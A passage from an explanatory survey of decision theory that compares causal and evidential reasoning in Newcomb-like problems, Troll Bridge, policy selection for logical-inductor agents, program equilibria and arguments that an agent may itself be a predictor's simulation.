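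Lu would refuse the coin even if the stated accuracy were genuine. He imagines a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties even though he picks a side as soon as the kicker steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. Lu thinks using it would be pointless because the goalkeeper has already chosen. But if the goalkeeper's record holds for kicks taken without the gadget, players who don't use it score 1% of the time and players who use it score half the time. Lu accepts that CDT agents would do badly in a genuine case of this kind, but he blames the situation they are in.

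According to Schwarz, CDT may permit no choice in the third case. An agent undecided between the cities expects to die, so any definite choice looks better. An agent certain it will buy the toss would rather save the fee and go straight to Aleppo. Schwarz suggests that decision theory might give no answer here, or might rank the unstable options by how good each looks to an agent that has settled on it. That ranking puts buying the toss first, which is the intuitive answer, but it compares the same figures that EDT uses.

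### Predictors that penalise randomising

A game can also penalise randomising, as Nozick's rule does in Newcomb's problem. Armendt mentions Paul Weirich's version of Death in Damascus, in which Death notices if the man uses a mixed strategy and finds him wherever he is. Similarly, Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller can leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. No choice is then ratifiable, since a buyer who knew that he was going to randomise would rather buy nothing, and one who knew that he was going to buy nothing would expect both boxes to be full and would rather buy one.

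A CDT buyer might suspect that both boxes are empty and avoid this trap by buying neither. So Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who removes the money if she sees the buyer toss a coin, and otherwise fills the boxes as in the original game. Randomising now causes a loss, so a CDT buyer avoids it. He again picks a box outright and loses money on average.

Causalists may call such rules unfair. Armendt describes them as an outside restriction on the agent's options, and any theory will do badly against a predictor that punishes people for using that theory. But a rule about randomising concerns what the agent does, since the agent's probabilities determine how often it takes each box. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the decision to toss a coin should be as predictable as any other, even if the result is not.

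A better objection applies to the strictest version of the rule, in which the seller punishes any randomising at all. She must then distinguish a buyer who always takes the first box from one who takes it 999,999 times in a million, and running the buyer's program a few hundred times would almost never reveal the difference. If a predictor can only sample the agent's behaviour in this way, small changes in the agent's probabilities have small effects on its payoffs. The result of Bell and colleagues then guarantees at least one stable policy, though not necessarily a good one. The objection doesn't apply to the seller who watches for a coin, because she needs to see only one toss.

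### Troll Bridge

In the game Troll Bridge, the environment reacts to exploration itself. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which includes exploring. In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, crossing safely is worth 1, staying put 0.5, and crossing when the troll blows up the bridge 0. Nobody profits from the explosion, so the agent's loss is a missed prize, as in Newcomb's problem.

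Suppose the agent explores in 1% of 10,000 rounds and crosses in half of those. If it habitually crosses, it gets across safely 9,900 times and fails 50 times. Crossing averages about 0.995, so LIEDT, which counts all its experience, keeps the habit. If it habitually stays put, every crossing it tries ends in an explosion, and it never learns that habitual crossing would be safe. LICDT counts only exploratory crossings, so it stays put whichever habit it starts with. With these payoffs, catching more than half of the exploratory crossings is enough for the troll to keep an agent from learning to cross.

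The forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits all its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a worse problem for agents that reason about proofs. Its troll also blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. Let B be the statement "if I cross, the bridge blows up".

1. Suppose the agent has a proof of B. It is then certain that crossing is worse than staying put.
2. It would therefore cross only if it were exploring or if its logic were inconsistent.
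3. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so B is true.
4. A proof of B would thus make B true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof.
5. The agent finds the proof and stops crossing, except when it explores.

An agent built on logical induction might cross safely for years, then find this proof and stop. Weighing the risks does not help, because the agent becomes certain that crossing would lead to the explosion. In another version, crossing pays 10 and staying put pays 0, and the agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would cost it only 0.000001. One step of the proof relies on exploration, which, together with the chicken rule, was meant to protect agents from such misleading proofs.

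*Musings on Exploration* calls the game unfair because agents learn about causes by running randomised experiments, and the troll attacks that ability. A person would fare no better against a troll that blew up the bridge whenever it detected the thought of trying something unusual. This is a good excuse for an agent that never learns to cross because every attempt fails, but a poor one for an agent that gives up a habit that has worked thousands of times because of a proof about its own possible malfunction.

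*Passing Troll Bridge*, another forum post, looks for a way around the proof. In a standard logical inductor, a trader can bet an enormous sum on any proved statement without risk, so the market comes to assign it a high probability. The post limits the size of these bets. A rich trader who bets on safe crossing can then keep its probability high despite a proof of B, so the proof's first step fails and the agent crosses. The argument relies on one conjecture about gamblers with unequal funds, and the post describes its solution as "horribly hacky".

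In an earlier example, Garrabrant argued that a rich trader could make an agent that doesn't explore take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill forever. According to *Passing Troll Bridge*, that argument is invalid, because once someone proves what the $10 is worth, another trader can use the same enormous bets to outbid the rich one.

A simpler way to cross the bridge is to stop conditioning on acts. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that an agent passes Troll Bridge easily if it asks what would happen if it crossed, as CDT does, instead of treating crossing as evidence about itself. But the agent needs a way to answer that question other than exploration. LICDT gets its answers from exploratory crossings, all of which end in an explosion.

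## Changes to the agent or the predictor that restore one-boxing

An agent that learns from exploration two-boxes against an approximate simulator because the simulator cannot predict its exploratory actions. Changing how the agent explores, or giving the predictor the agent's random bits, can make those actions predictable and so restore one-boxing. The agent could also one-box if it chose between policies instead of actions, or drew different conclusions from its records.

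### Exploring on a schedule

Suppose the agent explores in every hundredth round instead of consulting remote digits of pi. An approximate simulator can count rounds, so it predicts every exploratory act. Whatever its usual choice, the agent gets only $1,000 when it explores two-boxing and $1,000,000 when it explores one-boxing. It therefore learns to one-box habitually, as it would against an exact simulator. *Predictable Exploration* considers a rule like this but raises two objections.

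One objection is that the agent can also predict the schedule. In round 101 it knows it will act from habit, so the probability of any other act is close to zero, and the expected payoff given that act may be undefined or badly wrong. The rich trader in Garrabrant's 5-and-10 example could keep a false belief in place about what one-boxing yields in ordinary rounds, since every bet on it would lapse. The result of round 100 would help only if the agent assumed round 101 worked the same way.

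The other objection is that opponents can exploit a predictable agent. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection pays each player $1 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the agent usually defects but cooperates in every hundredth round, an opponent that knows the schedule can defect in those rounds too. The agent then gets nothing from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so it goes on defecting. Scheduled exploration also shows only what happens when the agent is certain to take an act, so it gives no information about games in which the agent ought to randomise. In Death in Damascus, for example, Death would predict every scheduled trip to Aleppo and be waiting there.

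To deal with exploitation, the post suggests exploring policies instead of acts. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. Call the opponent's probability c and the small addition ε, and suppose that the estimate is correct. In this game, cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other player $2, so the opponent expects

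1 − c + 2(c + ε) = 1 + c + 2ε

dollars. The opponent therefore gains by cooperating more, until c reaches 1 − ε and NicerBot always cooperates. Beyond that point, more cooperation earns nothing in return.

LIEDT and LICDT, the two learning agents built on logical induction, would defect against NicerBot because they treat its estimate of them as fixed, as they do the contents of the opaque box. A shrewder opponent might deliberately defect until the agent tried an even more generous policy. The agent can still predict its own exploration schedule, whether it explores acts or policies.

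### Choosing a policy before thinking hard

Any repair faces a difficult test in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing time than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program and find out whether the opaque box is full before it chooses. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way. The predictor cannot run the agent's whole computation, but it can work out that such an agent will two-box, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent therefore misses out on the million, seemingly because of its extra computing power.

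Demski, posting as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed that the agent decide in two stages on each day n:

1. The agent runs its logical inductor only as far as an earlier day, f(n), and uses those prices to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an act.
2. The agent then runs the inductor to day n and does what the policy tells it to do.

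For example, f(n) could be log₂ n, in which case the market of day 20 would choose the policy for day 1,000,000. That market may not yet trade in statements that name day 1,000,000, so it estimates how well each policy does on an unspecified day x, given that f(x) = 20.

The agent still explores by sometimes choosing a policy at random, using bits that the early market cannot predict. If the predictor can run the market as far as day g(n), which lies between f(n) and n, it can repeat the whole first stage, including the random choice of a policy, and so predict the exploration. The exploration remains unpredictable to the early market, as it must be, which answers the objection that an agent foresees its own schedule.

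In Agent Simulates Predictor, the early market is still uncertain about what the predictor will do, so it can learn that one-boxing policies go with full boxes and two-boxing policies with empty ones. It therefore chooses a one-boxing policy. When the agent later simulates the predictor and finds that the box is full, its policy is still to one-box.

The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its estimate. If the predictor fills the box whenever its estimated probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent does best by one-boxing with a probability just above 95%. At 96% it averages $1,000,040, $40 more than it would get by always one-boxing. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its estimate, the agent does best by always one-boxing.

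The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one. But if it grows too fast, most of the policies on it will have unreliable estimates, and the policy with the highest estimate will probably be one the market overrates. abramdemski argues that some slower rate of growth would let traders profit by betting against the overrated policies, which would correct the prices.

Choosing between policies also works against a predictor that knows only the agent's probability p of one-boxing. The agent built by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, compares policies by the lowest payoff each could give under any hypothesis it cannot rule out. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor of accuracy r reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability (2r − 1)p + (1 − r).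 The average payoff of a policy is then

M[(2r − 1)p + (1 − r)] + (1 − p)K.

This rises with p if r > 1/2 + K/(2M), the same accuracy above which one-boxing has the higher expected value on the usual evidential calculation. With a prize of $10 and a sure sum of $1, the threshold is 0.55, and in simulations the agent two-boxed below it and one-boxed above it. Even at r = 1, this predictor is an approximate simulator, and an agent that learns the values of acts would two-box against it. But Aryal and colleagues give their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. The experiment does not show how an agent would discover that predictions depend on its policy.

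### Why nobody knows how early to choose

Policy selection works in Agent Simulates Predictor only if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). If the agent chooses its policy too late, the predictor cannot reproduce the choice, the market may already be able to predict what the predictor will do, and the agent two-boxes again. If the agent chooses too early, it relies on a market that has learned very little. The right time to choose differs from problem to problem, but the same f is used for all of them.

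Counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a predictor asks for money after a coin toss, shows the same trade-off. Suppose the coin is a distant digit of pi. The predictor says that the digit is odd and asks for $100. If the digit had been even, it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent is one that pays when the digit is odd. A policy of paying is worth an average of $4,950 to a market that has not computed the digit, but −$100 to one that has. The agent therefore pays only if the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n). With a slower-growing f, the agent also pays on easier digits but takes longer to arrive at sensible policies.

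In the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo asks whether the agent could add a stage, using the market of day f(f(n)) to decide how to use the market of day f(n). Martín Soto replies that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much too soon, but base the first decision on a market with even less information. He thinks that no general solution exists. A market may be too early to include information that the agent should use, or late enough to include information that it should ignore. The agent can distinguish the two kinds of information only if it has already thought about the information or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

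Armstrong suggests that the agent could look for such problems at the start and commit as soon as it finds one. abramdemski answers that a logical inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise the problem. The post itself calls the method "a dirty trick" and says it offers no guidance on choosing f.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that relies on proofs may have no suitable time to choose. It would have to choose early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are sound. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, these two periods are very unlikely to overlap. A logical inductor is better placed because it can learn from experience to trust a stronger reasoner, without a proof that the reasoner is sound.

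Even a good choice of f does not help in every problem. abramdemski expects the agent to stop crossing the bridge in Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing, because the early market will eventually find the misleading proof. Paul Christiano doubted this argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted to cross. *Passing Troll Bridge* later based its solution on a trader of this kind.

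### Learning which causal graph fits

Armstrong's own fix, in *ACDT* (2020), keeps causal decision theory (CDT) but lets the agent learn what its acts influence. The paper starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. CDT removes all arrows that point to the agent's decision and chooses the act with the best effects. ACDT, short for "(a)causal decision theory", also removes them, but then considers possible arrows from the decision to everything else in the graph. It learns from experience which graph predicts best and chooses as CDT would on that graph.

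In Newcomb's problem, one graph has an arrow from the decision to the prediction and another does not. After trying both acts a few times, the agent finds that the graph with the arrow lets it predict the contents of the box better, so it one-boxes. It learns in the same way to leave Armstrong's guessing game and to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. The arrow means only that the agent predicts better by treating the prediction as an effect of its decision, and need not represent an influence that runs backwards in time.

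An ACDT agent can also learn to leave an arrow out, as in XOR Blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor sends her a letter if exactly one of the following is true: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. Given the letter, paying is good evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But her payment affects only whether she gets a letter, not whether there are termites. With enough similar cases, an ACDT agent finds that an arrow from the payment to the letter improves its predictions and an arrow from the payment to the termites does not, so it refuses to pay.

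Whether ACDT one-boxes depends on how the agent tries the acts. Suppose an approximate simulator predicts the agent's habitual act but none of its exploratory departures from it. While the habit stays the same, an arrow from the act to the prediction doesn't help explain the agent's records, and ACDT two-boxes. If the agent instead pools records from when it habitually one-boxed and when it habitually two-boxed, most of the full boxes occur when it one-boxes, which looks like evidence for the arrow. But a graph in which the habit influences both the act and the prediction fits the pooled records perfectly, and an agent that considered this graph would two-box.

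Armstrong proposes a change for counterfactual mugging that would also help here. The agent could draw the arrows in its causal graph from its policy or code instead of its act. It could then treat the prediction as an effect of its policy and choose a policy of one-boxing. This again turns the problem into a choice between policies, and the agent would need experience of more than one policy to learn from. Armstrong describes ACDT as slow and clunky at learning, and suggests giving it starting beliefs that favour the right graph once it has seen evidence of an accurate predictor.

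### Hiding the act from late knowledge

An early market is useful because its prices do not include information about what the agent will do, but they also leave out much other information. Suppose that two-boxing earns a bonus of $2,000,000 on days when a certain digit of pi is 7. The early market gives this a probability of 10%, so it values two-boxing at $201,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. An agent that relied on these estimates would one-box even after learning that the digit was a 7.

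Stiennon (2018), in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, tries to use the late market's information about other things while keeping the early market's uncertainty about the act. The agent averages the early market's estimates of an act's payoff given each possible digit, weighting each estimate by the late market's probability for that digit. Two-boxing is then valued at $2,001,000 if the late market gives 7 a probability of 1, and at $1,000 if it gives 7 a probability of 0.

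However, the digit may also reveal the act. If the agent always two-boxes on a 7, the act can be nearly certain once the early market takes the digit as given, and the market's estimate for the other act becomes unreliable. Stiennon therefore adds noise to the late information until it reveals nothing about the act to the early market, while preserving as much of the rest as possible. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics about a group without exposing facts about individuals. But if the act depends entirely on whether the digit is a 7, the agent cannot hide the act without hiding that fact too.

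Stiennon has since added a notice that the article has major flaws. The article's main theorem was that, with a suitable logical inductor, the agent does about as well as any agent that always takes the same act. Stiennon found that this requires a different measure of how much information to preserve. The result also depends heavily on which late facts the agent uses, and supplying many of them is not enough. Someone also has to tell the agent how early its early market should be. A policy such as "two-box if and only if the digit is a 7" would deal with the bonus more simply, but the agent in this proposal does not choose between policies.

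### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid asking what an untaken act would have yielded. Each hypothesis that their agent tests recommends an act and promises a reward. The agent also gives its own estimate of its reward in each round. It has to satisfy two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The total by which the rewards fall short of the promises in these tests must grow without limit.

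An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the act, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up without limit over time, so one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again.

Suppose this agent faces an exact simulator. Whenever it tests the hypothesis "one-box and get $1,000,000", it receives $1,000,000, so it may estimate less than that only a finite number of times. Its estimates also can't be too high on average, so it must earn about $1,000,000 a round, and only one-boxing pays that much. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least L whenever the agent takes it, the agent earns at least L on average in the long run. They conclude that their agents learn to one-box in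 Newcomb's problem.

A second theorem covers options whose payoffs look random to the agent but have a known average. It applies to a predictor that is right 99% of the time whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes, if the agent cannot predict the errors. The agent then averages at least $990,000 a round, so it still learns to one-box.

Neither theorem guarantees the million against an approximate simulator that foresees none of the tests. If the agent habitually two-boxes, one-boxing pays nothing whenever the agent tests it. The hypothesis that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 therefore fails every time, and the agent can meet both requirements while earning about $1,000 a round. Steady one-boxing would not meet them, because the hypothesis that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 would prove correct in every test. However, neither requirement rules out predictable tests. A predictor with enough time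 to run the auction would foresee each test, and the agent would then learn to one-box. LIEDT, in contrast, needs exploration that its own market cannot predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues are unwilling to require rational agents to randomise. In much of learning theory, an agent's goal is to minimise its regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best option would have earned. They show that this can be a bad goal when the predictor knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing pays p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes gets 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, since two-boxing would have paid 1, while an agent that always two-boxes gets 1/4 and has no regret. In general the regret is p²/4, so an agent that minimises regret gets the lowest reward it could get.

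### Giving the predictor the random bits

Kosoy has pointed out that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. If the bits are digits of pi, the predictor only needs more computing time. If they depend on a secret starting number or a physical device, someone has to give them to the predictor. Once the predictor has the bits, its simulation becomes exact and the agent learns to one-box.

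The predictor has to learn the bits before the agent does. If the agent received a list of its exploratory rounds in advance, it would have the same problem as with a public schedule. A designer could avoid this by giving the predictor the seed of a random generator and giving the agent only the generator's output, one bit at a time. The predictor doesn't need all the bits, since foreseeing just over 0.1% of the exploratory acts can be enough.

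Access to the bits also allows another approach to Agent Simulates Predictor. Kosoy suggests that an agent could learn a rule about only part of its situation: if it one-boxes and runs no program that takes too much computation for the predictor to simulate, the box is full. Following this rule reliably earns the million, so the agent would learn not to run the computationally demanding simulation of the predictor. It would learn from experience how much to compute, so nobody would have to choose f in advance, but it must be able to learn that running a program can itself affect its payoff.

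An agent that shared its random bits with everyone would do badly in other problems, such as Death in Damascus, where Death would find it every time, whether it went to Damascus or Aleppo. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* proposes that an agent should choose its policy predictably, and that the policy should be easy to predict where this helps the agent and hard to predict where it does not.

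### Programs that simulate each other

Game theorists have studied predictable policies in program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But even an extra space in one of the programs would break this arrangement, as Oesterheld explained to the podcast host Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*.

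Programs that respond to behaviour are less fragile. Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019) introduced one that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright, and every program before it then copies that cooperation. If ε is 0.01, the chain contains 99 simulations on average.

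This program is an approximate simulator if it runs its opponent with fresh random bits. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability p, it cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99p, whatever the opponent does in the actual game. With the payoffs used earlier, the opponent's expected payoff is 1.02 + 0.98p dollars, so a player choosing a program should submit one that always cooperates. An agent that compares acts with p fixed would find that defecting pays $1 more. Program games restore cooperation even with an approximate simulator because the players choose programs.

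*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines when private random bits are enough. With three players, Oesterheld's method may never finish, because if each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.99, every simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues instead have each program read a random sequence and count the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, which makes them act as if they were at earlier steps of a repeated game, and then responds to the simulated history.

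If all the programs read the same sequence, they can achieve any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. A program can still use private bits, but the others can detect that it has read them and may punish it. This resembles Nozick's rule against players who randomise, except that the rule now has a purpose, which is to stop players from using private bits to hide a defection.

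Without a shared sequence, some of these outcomes become impossible. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of the others have hired a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the pirates' programs normally cooperate, and the first pirate replaces his with one that defects with probability 3/4. The new program decides using a random number that stays the same throughout each simulated history. Each of the other two pirates can then see the defection in his simulation only 3/4 of the time, independently of what the other sees and of what the first pirate really does.

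If the other two pirates each hire a lawyer when they see a defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces. If they retaliate by defecting, he averages about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 he would get by cooperating, so the programs cannot sustain cooperation. With shared bits, the other two could hire lawyers in the same rounds.

Private bits are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act. The prisoner's dilemma used here has this form, because a player always loses $1 by cooperating and always gains $2 if the other cooperates. Newcomb's problem has it too, because the player gets M if the predictor fills the box and K for two-boxing. With such payoffs, a policy's average depends on how often each act occurs and not on how often they occur together, so a policy earns the same average from an exact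 simulator as from Aaronson's predictor.

### When a simulator has its own interests

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule, but a simulator with its own interests may respond less favourably. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) compare a simulator that learns an agent's exact act with one that learns only its probabilities. In their main example, Alice can lend money to Bob, whose robot will act for him. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 to Bob. If she walks out, nobody gains anything. She can also pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first.

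If the simulation reveals the exact act, there is a stable outcome in which both do better than if Alice walks out. If it reveals only the probabilities, simulation is useless:

1. Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. Alice would still trust it after simulation if it cooperated 99% of the time, so Bob can let it defect occasionally.
2. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, the $2,000 is gone whatever she does. She will trust the robot as long as trusting has a positive expected value, which is the case whenever it cooperates more than 5/6 of the time, or about 83%.
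3. Bob therefore lowers the robot's rate of cooperation to about 83%. Alice then gains almost nothing by trusting it, and she does not recover the $2,000.
4. She has no reason to simulate. Without simulation, Bob does best with a robot that always defects, so she walks out.

Alice's decision has a cut-off, as does that of the predictor who fills the box if one-boxing is at least 95% likely. In both cases, the agent does best to cooperate or one-box only just often enough to meet it. Newcomb's predictor accepts being wrong 5% of the time, whereas Alice's cut-off is the point at which she gains nothing by trusting. A predictor that filled the box with probability p, the player's probability of one-boxing, would remove the incentive to one-box less often, because any reduction in p would lower the player's expected winnings.

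Kovařík and colleagues also find games in which knowing the probabilities is enough. Suppose Alice can trust the robot partially, so that each side gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates and she loses only $25,000 if it defects. Bob's robot must now cooperate about 88% of the time, or Alice will switch to partial trust, which is worth less to him. At that rate, full trust is worth nearly $6,000 to her, more than the cost of the simulation. The game then has a stable outcome in which Bob usually submits such a robot, Alice sometimes simulates it, and both expect a profit.

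## When the agent may itself be the simulation

A predictor that runs the agent's program starts a second computation that reasons as the agent does. If the agent cannot tell which of the two it is, its choice may determine whether the predictor fills the opaque box. Even a CDT agent then has a reason to one-box, without its choice having to affect the past.

### A causal reason to one-box

Aaronson published this argument in his 2005 blog post. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a perfect simulation of you is you. He imagines a player whose mind wanders to a summer camp and some forbidden candy bars. She counts the letters in three names from this memory, gets 27, and one-boxes because 27 is odd. The predictor has to reproduce the memory and the train of thought to foresee her choice. Aaronson calls such a prediction "you-complete", because anyone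 who can make it reliably can predict everything else about her. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he says the real problem is to explain how one-boxing could be rational when the million is already either in the box or not. He answers that the player may be the simulation.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, makes the same argument, and recalls that the journal *Mind* rejected his paper on it twenty years earlier. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis described a predictor who copies the player atom for atom, and Neal finds it strange that Lewis did not consider that the player might be the copy.

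Suppose the predictor runs one exact simulation, and let w be the agent's probability of being that simulation. The agent cares only about what the real agent wins.

- If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. The real agent gets M more than if the simulation had two-boxed, whatever the real agent does.
- If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs K.

One-boxing is therefore better by wM − (1 − w)K on average, which is positive when w is above K/(M + K), or just under 0.1%. With one real agent and one simulation, the natural value of w is 1/2, and one-boxing is better by $499,500. Under EDT, the advantage is $999,000 if the simulation is perfect. The causal figure is half as large because it includes the effect of only one of the two copies.

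The argument still holds with a good deal of noise, provided the noise enters after the simulation. Neal imagines a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong boxes. If the assistant reverses a share n of the predictions, the simulated agent's choice is worth (1 − 2n)M instead of M. At w = 1/2, CDT still recommends one-boxing until n reaches 49.95%, the same limit as for an agent that learns from its winnings against a noisy exact simulator.

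A simulated agent that did not care about the real one would have no reason to one-box. Neal replies that such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real player and never knows that it is not her. He adds that she may have meant to give the money to charity. Very little concern is needed at w = 1/2, where the agent should one-box if, as the simulation, it would value a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent.

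### Two boxes for statistics, one for simulation

In his 2026 paper, Neal applies the argument only to predictors that simulate thought. If the predictor instead sorts people into categories, the player knows she is real, and Neal thinks she should take both boxes.

Neal starts from the smoking lesion, a standard example in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. Neal then supposes that the lesion affects people's decision rule rather than their desires. He thinks they should still smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion.

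In an "impersonal" Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would one-box, and otherwise fills nobody's. The players know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. If a player thinks both equally likely and regards herself as typical, then one-boxing should make her 80% confident that her box is full, so under EDT she should one-box. But because the opaque boxes all hold the same amount, every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer.

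In the ordinary problem, the predictor makes a separate prediction for each person. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where the predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church membership, library records or bowling scores. Whichever it uses, a player who knew exactly how her choice was connected with the prediction would do better to take both boxes, and Neal concludes that she should also take both if she doesn't know. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. He argues that her act is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns the connection, so she may reasonably choose differently once she knows it. Neal answers that, in the second lesion case, an EDT agent would pay to learn whether it had the lesion and then smoke regardless of the answer.

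This leaves the old dispute about where it was, I think, for the reader who began as a one-boxer.

 In the impersonal game one-boxers never leave richer than two-boxers, whereas in the town they usually do.

Neal treats near-perfect prediction as a different case. To be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to foresee whether a certain memory will surface while the player deliberates, or whether her pencil lead will break during a calculation. Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of her thoughts and surroundings could do this. He also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious. The player then can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulation, and according to CDT she should one-box. Neal concludes that CDT is right in both cases, and that the appeal of one-boxing against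 a near-perfect predictor is no evidence for EDT.

Neal doubts that anyone could build such a predictor for humans, partly because quantum physics does not allow exact copying of an unknown state. Copying a program is easy, but he sets that case aside. He is unsure whether the right choice for an AI is the same as for a human, or whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one. He also leaves open whether a simulation could be too accurate to count as statistics but too crude to be conscious. He allows that FDT's rival explanation of one-boxing might have an advantage for such a simulation.

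### A majority vote among unreliable simulations

A predictor that cannot simulate a player perfectly might run several simulations and go with the majority. Neal works out the case of three. Suppose the real player and each simulation one-box with probability p, using separate random draws. The probability that at least two of the three simulations one-box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real player's average payoff is qM + (1 − p)K. This is highest where 6p(1 − p)M = K, at p ≈ 0.99983. The player does best to two-box about once in 6,000 times, and averages eight cents more than the million.

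The player can gain by randomising because the prediction depends on a vote among simulations. If she two-boxes with a small probability e, she gains eK on average, but she loses the million only if at least two simulations two-box, which has a probability of about 3e². At e = 1/6,000, she gains about 17 cents on average and loses about 8. With a single simulation, she would lose the million with probability e, so two-boxing would never be worth the risk.

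A player who doesn't know which of the four she is reaches the same answer. She has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs K. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, but her vote matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing is therefore better by

[6p(1 − p)M − K]/4,

which is zero at the p that maximises her payoff. If she considers a higher p, two-boxing looks better, and if she considers a slightly lower one, one-boxing does.

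The formula also has a bad solution. If all four players always two-box, no single vote can change the prediction, so a player who switches to one-boxing gains nothing and might lose $1,000. CDT then permits the agent to keep two-boxing for $1,000 a round.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that one-boxes by habit but two-boxes in 1% of rounds to explore, if each simulation draws its own random bits. The table extends Neal's formula to other numbers of simulations.

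| Simulations | Predictor is right | Agent's probability of being simulated | Causal advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.02% | 1/2 | $499,500 |
| 3 | 98.97% | 3/4 | $14,600 |
| 5 | 98.999% | 5/6 | $323 |
| 7 | 99.000% | 7/8 | −$108 |

Extra simulations make the predictor slightly more accurate, but they also make it less likely that any one simulation's vote will decide the prediction. With seven simulations, two-boxing looks better. The figures are the same if the agent habitually two-boxes and explores one-boxing, so it would two-box under either habit. A predictor that took the majority vote of a very large number of simulations would predict the habitual act in almost every round, as the approximate simulator does.

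### The rule for dividing belief between copies

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far the argument extends. Their simplest case is a predictor that is right 75% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. One-boxing then averages $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. They model the predictor as tossing a fair coin. On heads, it fills the box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates the agent exactly and follows the result. If the agent one-boxes, the box is full with probability 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, as required.

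The agent must now decide how likely it is to be the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, "halfers" say that the probability of heads is 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake in either case. "Thirders" say it is 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads. Neal (2006) defends 1/3.

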